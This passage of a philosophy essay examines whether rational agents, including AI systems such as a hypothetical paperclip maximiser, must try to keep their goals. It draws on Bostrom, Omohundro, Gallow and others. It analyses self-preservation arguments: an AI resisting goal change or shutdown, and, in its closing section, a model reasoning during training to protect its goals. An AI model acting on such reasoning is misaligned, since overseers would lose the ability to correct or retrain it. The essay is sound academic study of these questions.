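Some bad practices also fit the formula. Cruelty often leads to more cruelty, and two feuding families might take pride in ever more ingenious revenge. Grietzer acknowledges that some forms of "anti-excellence" promote themselves. An agent that promotes x x-ingly therefore still needs some way to judge whether x is worth promoting.

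## Whether an agent with a goal must try to keep it

Even if we can't infer an agent's final goal from its skill at choosing means, we might be able to predict how it will react to attempts to change that goal. Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro have both argued that a skilled agent will usually try to keep its goal, because keeping a goal is normally a means to achieving it. If they are right, reasoning about means gives an agent a motive to resist anyone who tries to change its ends.

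### Keeping a goal as a means to it

A machine that wants paperclips will probably make more of them next year if it still wants them then. Bostrom concludes that it has a reason now to prevent changes to its final goal. Doing so is called goal preservation. The argument applies only to final goals. If the machine finds a cheaper steel supplier, it should readily give up the goal of buying from its current one.

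Bostrom's list of instrumentally useful things also includes survival, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. His instrumental convergence thesis is that these would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thinks goal preservation is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself can lose any particular copy as long as another continues to pursue the goal. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom finds the word misleading because filing a tax return, for example, serves almost everyone's goals even though nobody has a drive to do it.

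*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes Omohundro and Bostrom's theory as pretty much the "only game in town" for making decent guesses about artificial general intelligence. But the theory allows that an agent may sometimes change its goals. If others can inspect an agent's goals, they may refuse to deal with it until it adopts keeping its agreements as a final goal. An agent may also want to become more compassionate, or find that part of its utility function takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The maximiser should obey if that would lead to more paperclips than refusing.

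In these cases the agent's present goals favour the change, as they did when Mara stopped caring about beating her brother at chess. Her case also shows why the argument needs care when an agent has several goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole, and the same is true of preserving a goal. Keeping the wish to win would have helped Mara win, but the wish was spoiling her visits.

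With these qualifications, it is hard to deny that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. It is less clear that giving up the goal would be irrational.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can give up a goal without ever failing to take a means that rationality requires. It can take suitable means to the goal for as long as it has it. Once it has given the goal up, it may do nothing more to achieve it, but then it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has.

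The argument relies on a distinction between means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, and ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. A woman who thinks killing is wrong has a reason to refuse a drug that would make her want to kill, but that reason comes from the wrongness of killing. Defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis can't rely on such reasons, because they want to make predictions about agents with almost any goal, however pointless or cruel. They also can't assume that an agent would be worse off for changing its goal, since a machine might have no well-being to lose.

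In one of Southan and colleagues' examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button this evening. She doesn't press it, and the next day she has no interest in the wall and leaves it unfinished. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never means-irrational, because on the first day she has the goal and paints, and on the second she no longer has it.

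Critics reply that Marian goes wrong on the first evening, when she declines to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she presses the button. Pressing it is therefore a necessary means to her end, just as buying paint was.

The paper anticipates this reply and accepts that people are normally irrational if they make sure now that they will later lack the means to their ends. Marian would be irrational, for example, if she threw away her brushes that evening. But the paper makes an exception when what she will lack is the goal itself, because while she still has the goal, abandoning it can't be the reason she fails to achieve it, and by the time the failure comes, the goal is no longer hers.

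This rejoinder relies too heavily on when the failure happens. If Mara intends to cross tonight and doesn't intend to book, she is already irrational this afternoon, even if a friend books for her and she gets across. Or suppose a woman wants her house to go to her sister when she dies, and knows she must sign a will tonight to bring this about. If she doesn't sign, the house will go to someone else, but only when she is dead and has no goals. She never fails to achieve a goal while she has it, yet she seems plainly irrational tonight. A defender of the rejoinder could answer that signing a will, unlike pressing Marian's button, is not a way of keeping a goal, but would then need some other reason to treat the goal as a special kind of means.

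### Dropping an end and letting it lapse

A better reason is that people can change their minds about their ends. If means-end coherence is a wide-scope requirement, Marian can satisfy it by giving up her end as well as by taking the means. It therefore matters what she does on the first evening:

- She might go on intending to finish the wall, believing that she will finish it only if she now intends to press the button, but not intend to press it. In that case she is incoherent, and the critics are right.
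- She might decide there and then that she doesn't care about the wall. In that case she has no end for which the button is a means, and Southan and colleagues are right.

Even a narrow-scope requirement would stop applying to Marian once she dropped her end. If a friend asked why she had lost interest in the wall, "No reason" would be an odd answer. But whatever is wrong with dropping a project for no reason, it isn't a failure to take the means to it.

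Coherence rules out keeping an end while knowingly letting it lapse, but it allows an agent to change its mind about any end. This fits ends that are intentions, which people form and drop. How it applies is less clear for a machine that treats changing its goal as another option and calculates the expected utility of doing so.

### Ten paperclips or thirty cakes

Suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips on Monday and will make another 10 on Tuesday if it keeps its present goal. Overnight it can switch to valuing cakes, in which case it will make 30 cakes on Tuesday and no paperclips. Whether it should switch depends on how it scores the two days:

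| Scoring rule | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both days by Monday's goal | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Each day by that day's goal | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| Monday only | 10 | 10 |

A machine that judges both days by Monday's goal will keep that goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom predict. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* explains that this prediction assumes the agent cares only about maximising its utility function and is intelligent enough to foresee which actions would alter that function.

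The score of 40 depends on counting a cake as equal to a paperclip, and nothing in the example justifies this. If a cake counted for a third of a paperclip, both options would score 20. A machine that scored each day by that day's goal could score even higher by adopting a goal that needed no work, such as wanting there to be sand on Boracay, and giving each grain an enormous value.

If only Monday counts, the options tie, and the machine's choice depends on how it breaks ties. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that a certain kind of agent will not modify its utility function, but that agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. With that rule, a machine that ignored Tuesday would keep its goal, though not as a means to anything. Without the rule, it might switch. But if the machine gave Tuesday's paperclips any weight, it would prefer to keep its goal.

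Everitt, Filan, Daswani and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, define three types of agent that differ in how they evaluate changes to themselves. All three look beyond Monday:

- A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present utility function and takes into account how it will behave after a change. It expects 20 paperclips if it keeps its goal and 10 if it switches, so it keeps it.
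- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. It scores switching at 40, so it switches.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function but overlooks the effect of changing itself. It expects to make 10 paperclips on Tuesday whatever it does tonight, so it scores both options at 20 and may switch by mistake.

The ignorant agent shows that, to protect its present goal, an agent must both judge the future by that goal and predict its own behaviour correctly. According to Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Everitt and colleagues proved that the option to self-modify is harmless for perfectly rational agents, but this does not hold for agents with bounded rationality. An agent that slightly misjudged the effects of a change to itself might accept one that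 was bad for its present goal.

### Does the scoring rule belong to the end?

An instrumentalist will probably say that the realistic agent is the rational one, because it serves the end it has when it chooses. We can then ask whether the scoring rule is part of that end or a further requirement of rationality.

Sometimes an agent's end already determines how to judge a change of goal. If the machine wants there to be as many paperclips as possible by Tuesday night, cakes made on Tuesday do not serve that end, whatever the machine wants by then. If it chose to switch its goal to cakes, it would be choosing what it believes to be the worse means to its present end.

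Other ends are conditional. Mara might want to swim tomorrow if she still feels like it in the morning. She has no reason to make sure that she will, and if she wakes up wanting to stay in bed, nothing has gone wrong. Southan and colleagues give the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers her some. She gives up this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. They don't count this as a failure, because she no longer has the goal on Tuesday. That is correct if Ronya only wanted to eat cake for as long as she had the goal. But if on Monday she wanted never to turn down cake, giving up the goal guaranteed that she would turn some down.

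We could even say that the hedonistic agent has the same end before and after it switches from paperclips to cakes, namely to satisfy whatever goals it has at the time. Every scoring rule would then belong to some end, and rationality would only have to choose the means. But then nothing an agent did could count as changing a final end. The same problem arises if we redescribe a paperclip maximiser's original goal after it switches.

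Suppose the machine wants only paperclips on Monday but knows that it could care about cakes on Tuesday. The content of Monday's goal doesn't settle whether Tuesday's goal should count in Monday's decision. People often take account of desires they don't yet have, as when someone who has just eaten packs a lunch for later. A neo-Humean can say that this person packs the lunch because they care *now* about not going hungry. But the claim that future ends count *only* if the agent cares about them now is a view about which ends supply reasons, not about means. The idea that reasons pass from ends to means is compatible with accepting or rejecting that claim.

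If we assume that only present ends count, a rational machine whose present end is to have as many paperclips as possible by Tuesday night won't choose to switch to wanting cakes. But it doesn't follow that rationality requires it to go on having its present end. Expected utility theory evaluates the choices an agent makes with the preferences it has at the time. If an accident or an argument changed the machine's preferences, the machine would not have chosen the switch, and making cakes on Tuesday would be rational according to the theory.

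### Gallow's random desires

Even if rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals, most agents might have goals that favour doing so. Gallow tests this idea on Sia, an imaginary superintelligence whose desires we know nothing about. He chooses at random the numbers that represent how well each possible world would satisfy her, under three conditions:

- We expect every possible world to satisfy her equally well.
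- A world is as likely to exceed this expected value by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- Learning how well some worlds satisfy her desires gives us no information about the others.

He counts an option as favoured if Sia is more likely to choose it than if all her options were equally likely. A favoured option can still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion may favour 500,000,000 over 456,034, but few will pick either.

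It is easy to invent cases in which Sia should change her goal because doing so is the best way to achieve it. Suppose she has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible, but pressing either button will make her want only to press the other. If she acts on her current desire each time, she will press left, right, left in three rounds, pressing left twice. If she starts with the right button to protect her original desire, she will press right, left, right, pressing left only once.

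If Sia makes a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. But when she has more options, or further choices to make later, Gallow finds three biases.

The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average of the values of its outcomes, and averages tend to be less extreme than the things averaged, so a gamble is less likely to be either the best option or the worst. This result also assumes that the random numbers for all worlds come from the same bell-shaped distribution. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia has about a 38% chance of choosing one, 33% of choosing another and 29% of choosing the third. The bias gives Bostrom little support. Sia can't easily foresee what she would do if she were more intelligent, so making herself more intelligent may leave more to chance.

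Another bias is towards acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is only a one in ten chance that she should take the first. But this isn't a bias towards staying alive. Suppose she can stop a game now and certainly survive, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, the bias favours playing, because playing can leave her with another choice and stopping can't.

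Sia's most important bias here is towards keeping her desires. Gallow imagines that she will later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, and that she can either keep her present desires or adopt new ones that will lead her to choose *a*. If she cares only about which prize she gets, she can never do better by changing her desires. Changing makes no difference if she prefers *a*, and she should keep her desires if she prefers *b*.

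She may also care about what her desires are, so Gallow distinguishes four outcomes:

1. She keeps her desires and gets *a*.
2. She keeps her desires and gets *b*.
3. She changes her desires and gets *a*.
4. She changes her desires and gets *b*.

The last outcome will not happen, because the new desires favour *a*. So Sia compares changing her desires and getting *a* with the outcome she prefers of the two in which she keeps them. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If each of the three remaining outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, the probability is two in three.

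The size of the bias depends on what changes are available. Suppose Sia could adopt any of five different sets of desires, each leading to a different outcome. If all seven outcomes were equally likely to be her favourite, she would have a two in seven chance of keeping her desires. That is twice the chance of any single change, but she would still probably change. Gallow doesn't say how often she would keep her desires across all the decisions she might face, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to those decisions. He expects the same mechanism to operate in many of them.

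Critics complain that his simplest models leave out the point of instrumental convergence, which is that agents put themselves in a better position for later. This objection has some force against what he says about resources and technology, but less against his result about desires, because that result involves a later choice.

Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but doesn't show that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. If Sia, his hypothetical superintelligence, is likely to keep her desires, she may be unlikely to let people shut her down to change those desires. But people might be useful to her, depending on what she wants. He grants for the sake of argument that her desires are random, though he thinks it fair to object that training her for a task would make her more likely to want to do it.

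### Promoting a goal, compared with what?

Bostrom's thesis also relies on the idea that some actions *promote* a goal. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what this means. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely, but this definition needs a baseline for comparison.

Comparing an action with doing nothing doesn't always show whether the action promotes a goal. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it unless he does something, such as pestering the department. Doing nothing is clearly the way to promote his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

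We could instead compare the probability of success after the action with the probability before it. Sharadin tests this with Artie's hopes of tenure:

| Artie's plan | Chance he adopts it | Chance of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 88% | 95% |
| Publish sporadically | 10% | 75% |
| Never publish | 2% | 0.1% |

Before Artie decides, his overall chance of tenure is about 91%. Publishing sporadically would reduce that chance to 75%, so on this account it would work against his goal, even though it is far better than never publishing.

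Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. This makes some claims about reasons less alarming. For example, whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, but we need to worry only if he is likely to face that choice.

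Almost any agent has a reason to seek extreme amounts of resources rather than none. That reason isn't very dangerous if the agent could seek a moderate amount instead, and for many goals a moderate amount is just as good. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is no more likely to succeed with a million dollars than with one dollar.

Bostrom has a partial answer. A machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to count them again and again, becoming slightly more certain each time. This works if the machine has nothing better to do and gives up nothing it cares about by using the resources, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants gum right now.

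Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better. If the goal is to count all the sand on a beach, counting 99% of it fits the goal better than counting 50%, even though neither achieves it. He argues that this view doesn't support Bostrom's conclusion either.

Sharadin's main example is resources, but the same question arises about keeping a goal. Pressing the button rather than doing nothing makes it more likely that Marian's wall will be blue. But if a reliable friend would finish the wall at her request, pressing the button might make a blue wall no more likely than asking the friend would. Similarly, suppose there is only enough wire for the paperclip machine to make 10 paperclips on Tuesday, and a second machine could make them just as well. The first machine could hand over the wire and switch to making cakes, and there would still be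 20 paperclips. Keeping a goal is necessary for achieving it only when nobody else will do the work. With unlimited wire, a machine with the goal of maximizing the number of paperclips would do better to keep that goal and work alongside the second machine.

### A model that reasons about its training

Developers don't choose the goals of real AI systems at random, so the behaviour of trained models could also bear on whether such systems will try to keep their goals. Suppose a model reasoned during its training about how its actions would shape future models, and acted to protect the goals it believed its developers wanted. This would support the prediction that some capable systems will try to preserve their goals. But it wouldn't show that letting those goals change would be irrational, any more than the fact that people often abandon their projects shows that doing so is rational. The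 model's end would also be unclear. If it wanted to do what its developers wanted, it might have the same reason to accept a new goal if they asked it to. Even if we knew exactly why the model reasoned this way, we would still need an argument about means and ends to decide whether Marian should have pressed the button.
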